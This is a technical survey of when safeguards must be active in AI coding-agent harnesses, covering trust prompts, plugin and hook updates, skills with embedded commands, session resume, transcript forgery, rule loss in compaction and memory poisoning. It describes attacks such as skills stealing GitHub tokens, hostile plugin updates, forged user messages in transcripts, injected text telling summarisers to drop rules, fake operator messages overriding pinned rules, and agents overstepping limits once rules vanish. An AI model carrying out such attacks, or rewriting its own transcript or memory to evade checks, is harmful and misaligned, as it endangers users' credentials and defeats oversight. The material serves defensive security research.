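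The search path is an environment variable, so a harness could refuse to let projects set it. But other variables can make Bash, Node.js or Python load a file of the project's choosing, and every program decides for itself what its variables mean. If D(p) is the set of variables that can make program p run unwanted code, the harness has to block

D(p₁) ∪ D(p₂) ∪ … ∪ D(pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are all the programs that might start during the session. Nobody can write out that list in advance. Suppose a reporting tool on the developer's machine loads a plugin from whatever file the variable REPORT_STYLE names. The harness's developers have probably never heard of the tool, and the name gives them no reason to block it. An update to a familiar program can add another such variable at any time.

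Lists that protect secrets have the same weakness. When a project defines a remote MCP server, Claude Code withholds a set of known credential variables from the address and headers it uses to contact the server. Anthropic notes that a variable outside this set, such as API_KEY, goes through unchanged.

A list of permitted variables is safer because it blocks unfamiliar names automatically, though it will break some projects that need their own variables. A harness can protect its own Git calls more simply by starting Git from a fixed location and taking the environment only from sources the project can't change.

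### Is acceptance consent?

Anthropic declined Adversa's report. As Adversa describes Anthropic's position, accepting the prompt is consent to the project's entire configuration. On this view, code that runs before the prompt crosses a security boundary, but if code runs afterwards, the boundary is working as designed. Adversa doesn't dispute that boundary, but objects that people can't give informed consent without knowing what will run, and that a reasonable user would take "trust this folder" to mean the code inside it, not access to everything outside. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

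Anthropic's position makes sense for a developer who is about to work on the project, and who will soon install its libraries and run its tests. Those commands usually run the project's code with the same privileges, so an MCP server adds little to the risk. Listing the servers also has limited value, since an attacker can call a server "linter" whatever it does.

The position is much weaker for someone who opens a project to find out whether it is safe, perhaps by asking the agent to review it. This person would not run the tests yet, and the newer prompt doesn't warn that accepting it may start a program. The red warning and separate approval for MCP servers that Anthropic built into Claude Code also suggest that accepting the prompt doesn't cover the whole configuration. In headless runs, only the person who set up the workflow could have consented, possibly long before a stranger proposed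 the change it is processing.

Adversa is therefore right about the wording, and the older prompt shows that better wording is possible. Attackers already exploit the gap between what people think they are accepting and what runs. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. Once a developer trusted a project, Visual Studio Code ran a task from it.

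### Would people read a better prompt?

No published user study appears to have tested folder-trust prompts. A close parallel is the setting on sites that host machine-learning models that lets a downloaded model run its own code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that many developers did not fully understand what code would run when they "trusted" a model, or whether anything would isolate that code.

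Other studies cover the approvals that agents request while they work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, since people tend to overstate their own caution. The paper also cites a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that users are careless, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

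Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

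Their survey also gives some support to Adversa's argument that prompts should list what will run. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because these developers had something concrete to check. But careful people may both inspect code and scrutinize actions, so the result doesn't prove that a more detailed prompt would make anyone more careful.

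### When a program answers for the user

A program can create the trust record itself, so that no person accepts the prompt. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (Koch, 2026) describes a program that starts new Claude Code agents and gives them notes from the developer's earlier work. In January 2026, trust prompts were intercepting the text that the program typed into the terminal. Koch changed the program to create the trust records before it launched each agent, so that the prompts would not appear. If one appeared anyway, the program treated it as an error and abandoned the launch.

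The program also turned off permission checks. Koch considers this necessary for unattended work and acceptable for one developer on a personal machine, but not on shared systems. That defence is fair for folders whose contents the developer knows, but the program picks out folder paths from a plain-language request and creates trust records for whichever folder it finds. Koch describes checking the path for dangerous characters, but doesn't describe any check on who wrote the files. A newly downloaded project would get the same trust records as one the developer had maintained for years.

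Part of this method has probably stopped working. The program wrote its MCP approvals to a local settings file inside the project, and since version 2.1.207 Claude Code has waited for the trust prompt before applying approvals from that file in a new folder. But if a harness stores the user's answers in ordinary files, another program running under the same account can probably write them too, and the harness then can't distinguish a person's decision from a script's.

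Some products let users trust projects in advance as a standard feature. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes an option in its coding assistant, Bob, that trusts a parent folder and, automatically, every folder inside it. If that includes folders added later, a user can trust a project before it is on the machine.

### One approval, several approvals or a disposable machine

A single broad approval suits projects that the developer wrote or already runs. It works less well for other projects because the developer can't accept the harmless parts and refuse the rest.

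Separate approvals solve that problem. Adversa recommends showing a dedicated MCP prompt with refusal preselected, requiring approval for each new server, and preventing projects from approving their own servers. However, a developer who opens ten new projects a week, each with three servers and two hooks, would then answer 60 prompts instead of 10, and would probably read the later ones less carefully.

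Asking a person for permission can provide little protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants decided on each action separately, while others first set standing rules to allow, ask about or refuse whole categories. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the separate decisions did. Broad permission was rarely the direct cause, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Separate approvals can also let many bad requests through.

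A harness can ask fewer questions by asking only about things the project contains, or by waiting until the user needs them. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* describes a Restricted Mode in which people can look at a project without trusting it. The editor asks for trust if they try to open a terminal, and stays restricted if they cancel. Zed, another code editor, opens every new project in a restricted mode. Restricted modes let people do some work without accepting a trust prompt, which CoCo's locked chat window does not.

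A disposable environment, such as a temporary virtual machine, protects users even if they accept a prompt they should have declined. Datadog Security Labs recommends opening unfamiliar projects in one that holds no sensitive credentials. The whole harness has to run inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but hooks and local MCP servers run outside that sandbox, as Soldani points out. The agent needs access to its model, so the environment usually contains at least one key worth stealing. A short-lived key with a low spending limit would reduce the damage.

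In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. This willingness is sensible if the environment contains nothing valuable, but risky if the developer has connected it to their home folder. The protection also ends when the developer copies the project back to an ordinary machine and opens it there. A disposable environment is still the best of the three choices for an unfamiliar project, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a malicious server in a prompt.

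## Which safeguards must be active before an extension loads or updates?

A trust prompt covers the files in one folder. An extension often comes from somewhere else, such as a *marketplace* (a catalogue of plugins that a company or individual publishes). The extension's author can also change it long after the user approved it. The harness must therefore meet the ordering requirement when it first loads an extension and whenever the extension changes.

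### From catalogue to running code

Products name the stages differently and merge some of them, but loading an extension generally takes eight steps:

| Step | What the harness does | What must already be active |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Finds the extension in a marketplace or a folder | Rules about which sources it may use |
| Fetch | Downloads the files | A log |
| Verify | Compares the files with an expected hash or signature | A trusted copy of the hash or key |
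| Approve | Asks the user, or applies the organisation's policy | Verification, so that the answer applies to known files |
| Register | Adds hooks, tools and skill descriptions to the session | Approval and the sandbox |
| Start | Launches MCP servers and other background programs | The same |
| First use | Runs a hook, or loads a skill that someone invoked | Permission rules |
| Update | Replaces the files | Everything above, applied to the new files |

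The sandbox has to be ready before the harness registers an extension's hooks, because a hook can fire as soon as it is registered. Registration also puts text, such as tool names and skill descriptions, where the model will read it.

Some extensions don't follow this order. If an MCP server's entry downloads a package at launch, the code arrives during the start step, after the user has approved the server, so the verify step never covers that code.

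The step at which an extension's code first runs depends on its type:

| Extension | When its code first runs |
|---|---|
| Skill containing only instructions | After first use, if the model decides to run something |
| Skill with embedded commands | At first use, before the model reads the skill |
| Hook | At the first matching event after registration |
| Local MCP server | At the start step |
| Plugin | As soon as any of its components runs |

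For a plugin, safeguards usually need to be active before it starts running. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, Claude Code starts a plugin's MCP servers automatically when the plugin is enabled. A plugin can also contain *monitors*, which are background commands whose output goes to the model. By default, monitors start with the session, and they run outside the sandbox. They keep running until the session ends, even if the user disables the plugin, so a user who distrusts a plugin needs to close the session as well as disable it.

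Claude Code shows users more about a plugin than its trust prompt shows them about a project. Since version 2.1.145, the plugin's details have listed its skills, hooks and servers before installation, according to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*. Anthropic does not mention monitors among the listed components. If the plugin depends on other plugins, Claude Code installs them automatically and names them in the output after they are installed.

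### Commands that run before the model reads a skill

A skill consists mostly of written instructions, which the model can refuse to follow. In Claude Code, a skill can also contain shell commands in a special notation. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that when someone invokes the skill, Claude Code runs these commands and replaces each one with its output before sending the text to the model. A skill for summarising recent edits can use this to include the edits themselves.

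Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows why the order matters. The researchers found a public skill that was advertised as a way to rank Claude Code users against each other, but also contained instructions for the agent to send the user's GitHub access token to a website. They redirected the upload to a domain they controlled and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused.

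The researchers then used embedded commands to steal the token instead. By the time the model read the skill and said it would not execute it, the token had already been stolen. In later tests, Opus 4.7 ran the skill without noticing the theft. Both models are now out of date, but a more careful model would not have stopped the embedded commands, because they finish before any model reads the text.

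The test skill also included an entry to approve all shell commands in advance, so the same file supplied both the commands and the permission to run them. This is much like the projects that approved their own MCP servers. For a skill inside a project, Claude Code applies such an entry only after the user has trusted the folder.

An organisation can disable embedded commands in its managed settings, which users can't override. Claude Code then replaces each command with a notice that policy has disabled it. The setting doesn't affect skills that Anthropic bundles or the organisation manages.

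Checking skills only at startup isn't enough. Claude Code finds skills in a project's subfolders only when the model first reads or edits a file there, which may be hours into a session. It also watches skill folders and applies edits to a skill's text immediately, whereas changes to a plugin's hooks or MCP servers wait for a reload. This difference is hard to justify because skill text can contain commands, so an edit made during a session can add code that runs the next time someone invokes the skill.

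### What the user approved

When a user approves an extension, the harness has to record what the approval applies to. The more the record covers, the fewer changes can get past it:

| The approval applies to | A change it misses |
|---|---|
| The extension's name | Anything, if the name stays the same |
| Its version number | New files under the old number |
| Its definition (the settings entry that says what to run) | Edits to the scripts that the definition names |
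| Its full contents | Code that it downloads when it runs |

A version number is only a label that the author chooses. Claude Code identifies a plugin's version by the number in its manifest if there is one, and otherwise by the commit hash, which Git computes from the plugin's files and history. Anthropic's community marketplace pins each plugin to a commit after automated screening, so users should get the files that passed.

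Cursor used the weakest option until July 2025. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that the editor recorded its approval of an MCP server under the server's name alone. They called the flaw MCPoison. Events could happen in this order:

1. Someone who can edit a shared project adds an MCP server that runs a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the server.
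3. The first person changes the command but keeps the name.
4. The colleague gets the latest version of the project, and Cursor runs the new command without asking.

Cursor then ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project. This is a stale check, the TOCTOU fault discussed earlier, since the prompt appeared in time and described the server correctly. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needed write access to the shared project or to the victim's own machine, and getting that is harder than persuading a stranger to download something.

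Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, triggered a new prompt. Prompting for a space is excessive, but it avoids the need to decide which changes matter. The fix they describe covers only the entry, so if an approved entry runs a script from the project, someone could presumably still change the script without triggering a prompt.

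### How Codex came to review hooks

OpenAI added its protection in stages, which Datadog Security Labs traced through Codex's releases:

- Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks and execution policies from projects that the user hadn't trusted.
- Version 0.129.0 began hashing the exact definition of each hook, and skipped the hook until the user had reviewed that definition.
- Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

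The first change fixed a check that ran too late by preventing hooks from loading before the user had trusted the project. The second dealt with outdated checks by comparing hook definitions with approved hashes, which a new or changed definition doesn't match.

OpenAI's *Hooks* extends the same review to plugin hooks. Installing or enabling a plugin doesn't approve its hooks, so the user reviews them separately. Hooks that an organisation manages need no review, and a command-line option lets automated jobs bypass the review if the operator has checked the hooks some other way.

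The hash covers a hook's definition but not the files it refers to. If the definition tells Codex to run a Python script called `check.py`, someone can replace everything in the script without changing the hash. Most of the examples in OpenAI's documentation are short definitions that point to a script. To detect such changes, the harness would also need to hash the script and whatever it loads. Hashing the extension's whole folder is simpler, and works well for a plugin that keeps everything in its own folder.

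According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI tightened the rules for headless runs again in Codex 0.169.0, released on 13 November. This version keeps a project's configuration and MCP servers disabled in untrusted folders, even if the operator has chosen a sandbox mode that lets the agent write there. To trust the project, the operator must now use a separate option.

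### Hooks that arrive in an update

A user may install a harmless plugin and later receive an update that contains a harmful hook. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven harnesses and five model services in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*. They ran 40 cases on each of 25 combinations of harness and service, for 1,000 runs in total. Each case had a specific aim, such as collecting credentials or gaining extra privileges, and the environments contained only fake data. The researchers counted a run as a success only if outside checks confirmed every expected effect.

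The attack succeeded in 77.0% of runs. The rate was highest on Hermes, at 92.5%, and lowest on Claude Code, at 52.5%. Another 34 runs had only some of the expected effects, and no harness explicitly blocked a run. The choice of model made little difference on Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, because the harness runs a hook without any input from the model. It mattered more on some other harnesses, where the hook ran only when the model used a particular tool.

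These rates apply only to users who have already installed the plugin and received the update. If a tenth of a plugin's users received a hostile update, a 77% success rate would mean harm to about 8% of all its users. Products deliver updates differently. Claude Code automatically updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces, but by default it doesn't update those from third-party marketplaces, where a hostile author could publish more easily.

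Differences between harnesses are also poor evidence about how well each one checks updates. On Claude Code, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the goal was to gain privileges but in only 6.2% of those where it was to survive a restart. Li and colleagues attribute low rates like this one to network rules, file restrictions and isolation, which act after the hook has started.

The 65.0% result for Codex is puzzling because the attack changed only the plugin's description and hook configuration, which Codex's hashing should catch. Either the review was missing or bypassed in those runs, or something had approved the changed hooks. The figure therefore shows what a hook can do in Codex once it is allowed to run, and shouldn't count as a failure of the review.

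Li and colleagues also considered a version of the attack in which new hooks could not inherit the plugin's earlier approval. The attack's success rate fell from 92% to zero. This is expected because a hook that never loads can't do anything, but it shows that the attack depends on inherited approval. They recommend that harnesses require approval for each changed hook.

Scanning the files was much less effective. The researchers gave three scanners 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, found none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a code-checking tool, found 19 with general rules, and a set of rules written specifically for hooks found 20. Together, the three scanners found 21. None flagged a harmless plugin, but the researchers had made those themselves, and real harmless plugins may look more suspicious.

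Claude Code checks for plugin updates after a session has started, with a random delay of up to ten minutes. The running session continues to use the versions it loaded at launch, which keeps it stable. If Claude Code has updated a plugin, it tells the user to reload. The new version loads at the next launch even if the user ignores this message, so the message isn't a request for approval.

Auggie, Augment Code's command-line agent, updates all installed marketplaces in the background at startup by default. It logs failed updates but doesn't show them to the user, who may keep using a plugin with a known flaw without realising that the update to fix it failed.

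Asking about every update would delay such repairs and produce many prompts. A reasonable compromise is to ask only when an update adds or changes something that the harness will run automatically, and to show the user what changed. The old version can keep running while the user decides, unless it has a known flaw. This check would catch the attack that Li and colleagues tested, but it would miss harmful code in a script that the plugin already used. Few users could judge such a change from a prompt, so the extension also needs a sandbox that limits what it can reach.

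### When the safeguard is itself an extension

Many safeguards are extensions too. A company may use a hook to block dangerous commands, or install a plugin that scans other plugins. Such an extension has to load before everything it controls and be able to stop what loads later.

Codex skips a changed hook until it has been reviewed. That is the safe choice if the hook might be hostile, but if the hook is a security scanner whose definition changed in an update, the session continues without the scanner. Codex warns at startup that hooks need review, but someone in a hurry may carry on working. Hooks managed by an organisation avoid this problem because they don't wait for a review.

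Loading order alone may not help either. Codex starts all hooks that match an event at once, so one can't prevent another from starting, according to OpenAI. A security hook that runs at the start of a session therefore can't screen the other hooks that run then. Codex's hooks for checking tool use intercept only some shell commands, and if a hook returns an unsupported reply, Codex reports an error and lets the tool call continue. OpenAI describes these hooks as a guardrail and warns against treating them as a complete boundary.

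According to Mistral AI, Mistral Vibe loads a project's hooks before the user's and keeps the project's hook if two have the same name. Vibe does this only in trusted folders, but a user who trusts a project could still lose a hook they wrote to block dangerous commands. This would happen if the project had a hook with the same name, either by coincidence or because its author guessed the name. Vibe could prevent this by running both hooks or by using the user's hook instead.

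According to GitHub's *Hooks reference*, administrators of Copilot CLI can install policy hooks that users can't modify. On Linux and macOS, root must own the hook files, and other accounts must not be able to write to them. This protects a hook's definition from a project or plugin running under the user's account. Any script that the hook calls needs the same protection.

Installing several safeguard extensions creates a logical problem if each is supposed to check the others. Suppose x and y are both safeguards. If x governs y, it must be active before y has any effect, so A(x) < E(y). If y also governs x, then A(y) < E(x). But an extension can't become an active safeguard before its own code has run, so E(x) ≤ A(x) and E(y) ≤ A(y). Putting these together gives

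A(x) < E(y) ≤ A(y) < E(x) ≤ A(x)

which would mean that x became active before it became active. One extension has to go first, and the harness itself has to check that one.

### How Windows starts its antivirus driver first

Windows has addressed this problem since Windows 8. It needs some *drivers*, the programs that let an operating system use a device, before it can read the disk normally. Many drivers come from outside companies, as antivirus products usually do, and a malicious driver could interfere with an antivirus program that started later. Microsoft's *Early launch antimalware* describes how Windows starts one antivirus driver before any other third-party software.

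Microsoft's *ELAM Driver Requirements* gives the details of this feature, called Early Launch Anti-Malware or ELAM:

1. The boot loader copies the early drivers into memory, but they don't run yet.
2. The Windows kernel starts the ELAM driver.
3. For each of the other drivers, the kernel gives the ELAM driver information that includes the file's hash and its signing certificate.
4. The ELAM driver classifies the file as known good, known bad or unknown.
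5. The kernel starts or skips the driver according to a policy that the administrator can change.

A harness could reserve a similar place for one security extension. The harness would read the other extensions' files, pass them to the security extension for a decision, and enforce that decision itself before registering anything.

However, ELAM is weaker than this sequence suggests. By default, Windows starts drivers classified as good or unknown, including new malware that nobody has catalogued, and even bad drivers if the computer can't start without them. STIG Viewer's *Early Launch Antimalware, Boot-Start Driver Initialization Policy must prevent boot drivers* (2026), part of a security guide for Windows 11, confirms that this is still the default. Despite its name, the policy value containing "DEFAULT" is a stricter setting that allows only known good drivers.

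The ELAM driver also fails open if its data is missing or damaged. Microsoft requires it to start anyway and classify every driver as unknown, and the default policy lets unknown drivers run. Even with intact data, the ELAM driver has little time or memory to examine drivers thoroughly, with limits of half a millisecond for each driver, 50 milliseconds for all of them, and 128 kilobytes of memory for itself and its data.

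Windows unloads the ELAM driver once the early drivers have started, so another program has to take over. Microsoft recommends that the main antivirus engine start before the ELAM driver unloads, and that the engine be one of the drivers ELAM has checked. If the engine hasn't started, the ELAM driver can report an error that stops Windows from continuing. A harness that switches from a startup scanner to a separate monitor needs the same overlap, or extensions could load while neither is running.

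Windows lets unknown drivers start, which is reasonable because blocking the wrong one can leave a computer unable to boot. But a coding agent usually works without any given plugin, so a harness can leave an unknown extension disabled until someone has reviewed it.

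## What must be checked when an agent resumes a session or loads its memory?

When a developer closes a coding agent on Friday, the safeguards running inside its process stop too. By the time the developer resumes the session on Monday, a colleague may have updated the project, the company may have tightened its policy, and another program may have edited the saved conversation.

Soldani explains that Claude Code rebuilds a resumed session from two sources. The conversation and a few settings come from the *transcript*, the file where the harness saves the session. The software version, settings files, company policy and extension definitions are whichever ones the computer has when the session resumes.

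### What to restore and what to ask about again

A harness can restore a record of what happened, provided nobody has altered it. Restoring the agent's permissions needs more care, because the reasons for granting them may no longer apply.

| Saved state | What Claude Code does on resume | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reloads it from the transcript | Restore it after checking for alterations |
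| Permission mode | Depends on how the user resumes | Recompute it from current policy, and keep the saved mode only if it is stricter |
| Approvals given for one session | Probably drops them | Ask again when the agent needs them |
| Scheduled tasks | Restores most of those that are still pending | Ask again before the next run |
| Extensions | Loads the current definitions | Recompute from current policy, and ask again about any that changed |
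| Working files | Leaves them as they are | Read them again before relying on them |

Anthropic documents the loss of approvals only for a copy of a session opened in a new process. An ordinary resume probably has the same effect, but this is Soldani's inference.

Scheduled tasks need a new approval because they may run when nobody is watching. Working files don't need to be restored or approved, but the model may still rely on what it read before the session stopped. A harness could store a hash of each file the agent read and flag any changes to the model. Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool call that was in progress when the old process ended, which is sensible because the call may already have sent an email or deleted a record.

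Wang (2026) notes in *Agent Team Work Zone* that when Claude Code resumes a session, it restores the lead agent and the team's task list but not the other agents that ran inside the session, so the lead may send messages to agents that no longer exist. In Wang's solution, each agent writes its role, progress and commitments to files, which a new agent then reads. This makes the work recoverable, but it also gives an attacker more saved text to alter.

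Restoring too little can also be dangerous if a restriction is lost. A user can start Claude Code with a custom agent that has only a few tools. If Claude Code can't find that agent's definition on resume, it gives a warning and continues with the default tools, so the resumed session may be able to do more than the original. Claude Code also doesn't restore settings that the user passed on the command line. If those settings included a rule against deleting files, the user has to pass it again.

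The tighten-only rule for settings works here too. With stricter modes given higher numbers,

resumed strictness = max(saved strictness, current policy)

Claude Code doesn't always follow this rule. Suppose a developer switches to manual approval for a delicate job, but their settings file sets a looser default mode. When they resume the session from the terminal, it starts in the looser mode.

### A forged message in the transcript

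Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested what three agents accept when they resume: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They ran the agents in headless mode, using a new container without internet access for each run. In the longest runs, an agent wrote a file, resumed its session and read the file again. Afterwards the researchers inspected the container's processes, files and saved session. In some runs a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which showed what the harness would allow regardless of the model's choices.

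In the transcript test, researchers added a record that the user had never written. When the record used the transcript's own format, each of the three agents loaded it into the model's input as a user message in all eight of its runs. Records in the wrong format had no effect. The harnesses evidently checked a record's format but not its origin.

The added text was harmless, and the experiment didn't measure whether a model would obey a hostile version. But a forged user message has an advantage over an instruction hidden on a web page, because it is labelled as the user's own request. The web page reaches the model as tool output, which gives both the harness and the model some reason to distrust it.

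Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit, because the attacker must already be able to write to the user's files. That is a fair point about outside attackers, who could do plenty of other damage with such access, but the agent often has it too. With permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own transcripts. The attempt failed in Gemini CLI only because a filter on one shell feature happened to block the command. An agent that follows a hostile instruction in one session could therefore leave a false request for the next. The researchers notified the vendors.

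Resuming a session can also bring back hostile text from a transcript that nobody forged. In all 15 runs of another test, content that the agent had fetched was still in the transcript after the task ended.

### Does the permission mode come back?

Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task persisted in Claude Code after a resume, though it didn't run in headless mode, and that the permission mode was not carried over. The second finding seems to contradict Soldani, who writes that Claude Code does restore the mode. The difference comes from how the user resumes:

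| How the user resumes | Permission mode in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| From the terminal, by continuing the latest session or naming one | Usually the saved mode, but never the one that bypasses approvals |
| From the list of saved sessions | The mode a new session would have |
| In headless mode | The mode a new run would have |
| From inside another session | The mode of the current session |

All four routes can also restore plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes without making them.

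Both accounts can be right, because the experiments used headless mode, and Soldani also says that the saved mode doesn't normally return there. The behavior may also have changed between versions, though the difference can be explained without that. Soldani checked the handbook's first edition against version 2.1.241 and its second against 2.1.322, and the experiments used a version between those two.

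When a session resumes, Anthropic doesn't restore the bypass mode, so the user has to enable it again at launch. This is a good choice, because a developer who turned off approvals for ten minutes of work in a disposable folder shouldn't find them still off a week later.

### When a sleeping computer loses its measurements

Hardware engineers had already run into this problem with computers that sleep. When a PC suspends, the TPM, the chip whose registers hold the boot measurements, usually loses power. The operating system is supposed to tell the TPM to save its state before sleep, and the firmware tells it to restore that state on waking. Han, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *A Bad Dream*, showed what happens if a compromised operating system leaves out the first step:

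1. The attacker starts the computer with an altered boot loader and kernel, and the registers correctly record the change.
2. The attacker collects the measurements that an unaltered computer would have produced, mostly from the event log.
3. The computer goes to sleep without telling the TPM to save its state.
4. On waking, the firmware asks the TPM to restore a state that doesn't exist. The TPM returns an error but continues to accept commands.
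5. The attacker clears the registers and extends them with the good measurements in the original order.

Sleep let software reset the TPM's registers without restarting the machine. The registers then held the values of an uncompromised computer, and the TPM would sign them for any verifier that requested them.

The older TPM 1.2 standard handled missing state safely by having the TPM enter a failure mode and stay unavailable until the computer restarted. Under TPM 2.0, the firmware was expected to take "corrective action", but the standard didn't specify what that should be.

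Han and colleagues tested eleven configurations. They could reset the registers on all six with TPM 2.0. The false values didn't match the normal ones on one of these six, because the firmware had logged some measurements without adding them to the registers. Of the five with TPM 1.2, four entered failure mode and one kept its registers through sleep. One Dell computer was vulnerable with TPM 2.0 but not with TPM 1.2, even though its firmware version was the same.

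Han and colleagues recommended that TPM 2.0 also enter failure mode when it has no state to restore. Each manufacturer had to patch its own firmware, which the researchers warned could take a long time. Until a patch arrived, users of some computers could turn off sleep in the firmware menu.

They also broke tboot, a program that uses late launch to start a fresh chain of measurements. After sleep, tboot measured everything again but called its measuring functions through pointers in unmeasured memory. An attacker could redirect those pointers before the computer went to sleep. This flaw was easier to repair because a single patch removed the exposed pointers.

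If the record of a session's restrictions is missing or damaged, the harness should either refuse to resume or start with its strictest settings, in line with how TPM 1.2 treated missing state. Claude Code does the opposite when it can't find a custom agent's definition, because it falls back on the default tools.

### Detecting changes to a transcript

A harness could detect forged records with a *message authentication code*, a short value computed from some text and a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce the right code for a new or altered record. If each code also covers the one before it, the codes protect the order of the records, much like the TPM's extend operation:

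codeᵢ = MAC(key, codeᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

If an attacker edits, removes or reorders an earlier record, the codes no longer match. But an attacker could still cut records off the end or replace the transcript with an older copy without being detected, because the remaining codes would all be valid. To catch this, the harness has to store the latest code separately and compare it with the last code in the transcript on resume.

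The key and the latest code must both be stored where the agent and its hooks can't reach them. Keeping the key in the user's home folder adds little protection, since a program running under the same account could use it to approve its own forgery. Li and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes verifying what an agent loads when it resumes and keeping a log of tool calls that the agent can add to but not rewrite.

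If the codes don't match, the harness can still show the user the old conversation without giving it to the model, and let them copy what they need into a new session.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

A transcript can be missing a rule even if nobody has tampered with it. When a conversation grows too long, the harness *compacts* it by having a model write a summary to replace the older messages. On resume, Claude Code loads the latest summary and any messages that were not summarized, but not the messages that the summary replaced. By default, it also compacts a conversation of 200,000 tokens or more that the user has left for about an hour. If the summary omits a rule that a developer stated earlier, the rule could be missing from the session when the developer returns from lunch.

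In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often this leads an agent to break a rule. In each test, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and worked through a series of harmless tasks. Someone then asked for an action that the rule prohibited. Chen tested seven models on nine rules and checked their tool calls automatically.

No model broke a rule when it could see the full conversation. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never seen the rules, so compaction removed more than half of the rules' effect. In a check of five of the models, none broke the rule when the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of runs when the summary left it out.

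Compaction mainly affected rules that an organisation had set for itself, such as spending limits. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 points for dangerous actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous requests could miss the problem.

Whether the agent broke the rules depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. A company that chooses a model that follows rules well for its agent, but a cheaper one for summaries, may lose much of the benefit.

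*The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared conversation summaries that kept the agent's limits with summaries that left them out. Agents overstepped in none of the runs where the summary kept the limits and in 87% of the runs where it didn't, so shortening the conversation didn't cause the overstepping by itself. The study used four areas of work chosen because they produced many failures, so 87% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

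*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover the goal by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that was only in the conversation. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which probably made the losses larger. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

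An attacker can also make the summary omit the rules. Chen placed text in documents the agent read, asking the summarising model to leave out the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the first wording completely, but the most effective alternative led to violations in 65% of runs. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may write better summaries.

Chen's remedy is to *pin* the rules, which means the harness keeps them outside the summary and reinserts the exact text after every compaction. In the main tests, pinning reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

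Pinning failed in up to 17% of runs when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules. A label stating that nothing in the conversation could override them reduced the failure rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine rule changes need to arrive through a separate channel, because a model can't reliably recognise authority from text alone.

Claude Code partly pins its instructions. After a compaction, it rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so a rule written there comes back in full. Rules that apply only to certain files don't return until the agent next accesses a matching file. A rule the user typed into the conversation survives only if the summary includes it. A rule that must always hold belongs in the permission settings, which compaction doesn't affect.

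### Memory as untrusted input

Many agents also keep *long-term memory*, which is notes they save for later sessions. Like instruction files, these notes run no code and affect the agent only through the model. They are easy to trust too much because the agent wrote them, but a note may repeat what the agent read on a stranger's web page.

In tests by Li and colleagues, text that an agent wrote to a memory file appeared in the model's input at the next session in all three products. Notes in the user's general memory file appeared in every project. Deleting the file didn't remove the text completely, because the session transcript still contained a copy.

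Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied how an outsider could exploit this. The attacker in their study can't open the memory or pose as the user, and can only supply material for the agent to read. They identify four ways in which such material becomes a memory:

- The material tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful facts, and the material looks like one.
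- The harness compacts a conversation into memory, and the summary includes the material.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable skill, including a step that the attacker suggested.

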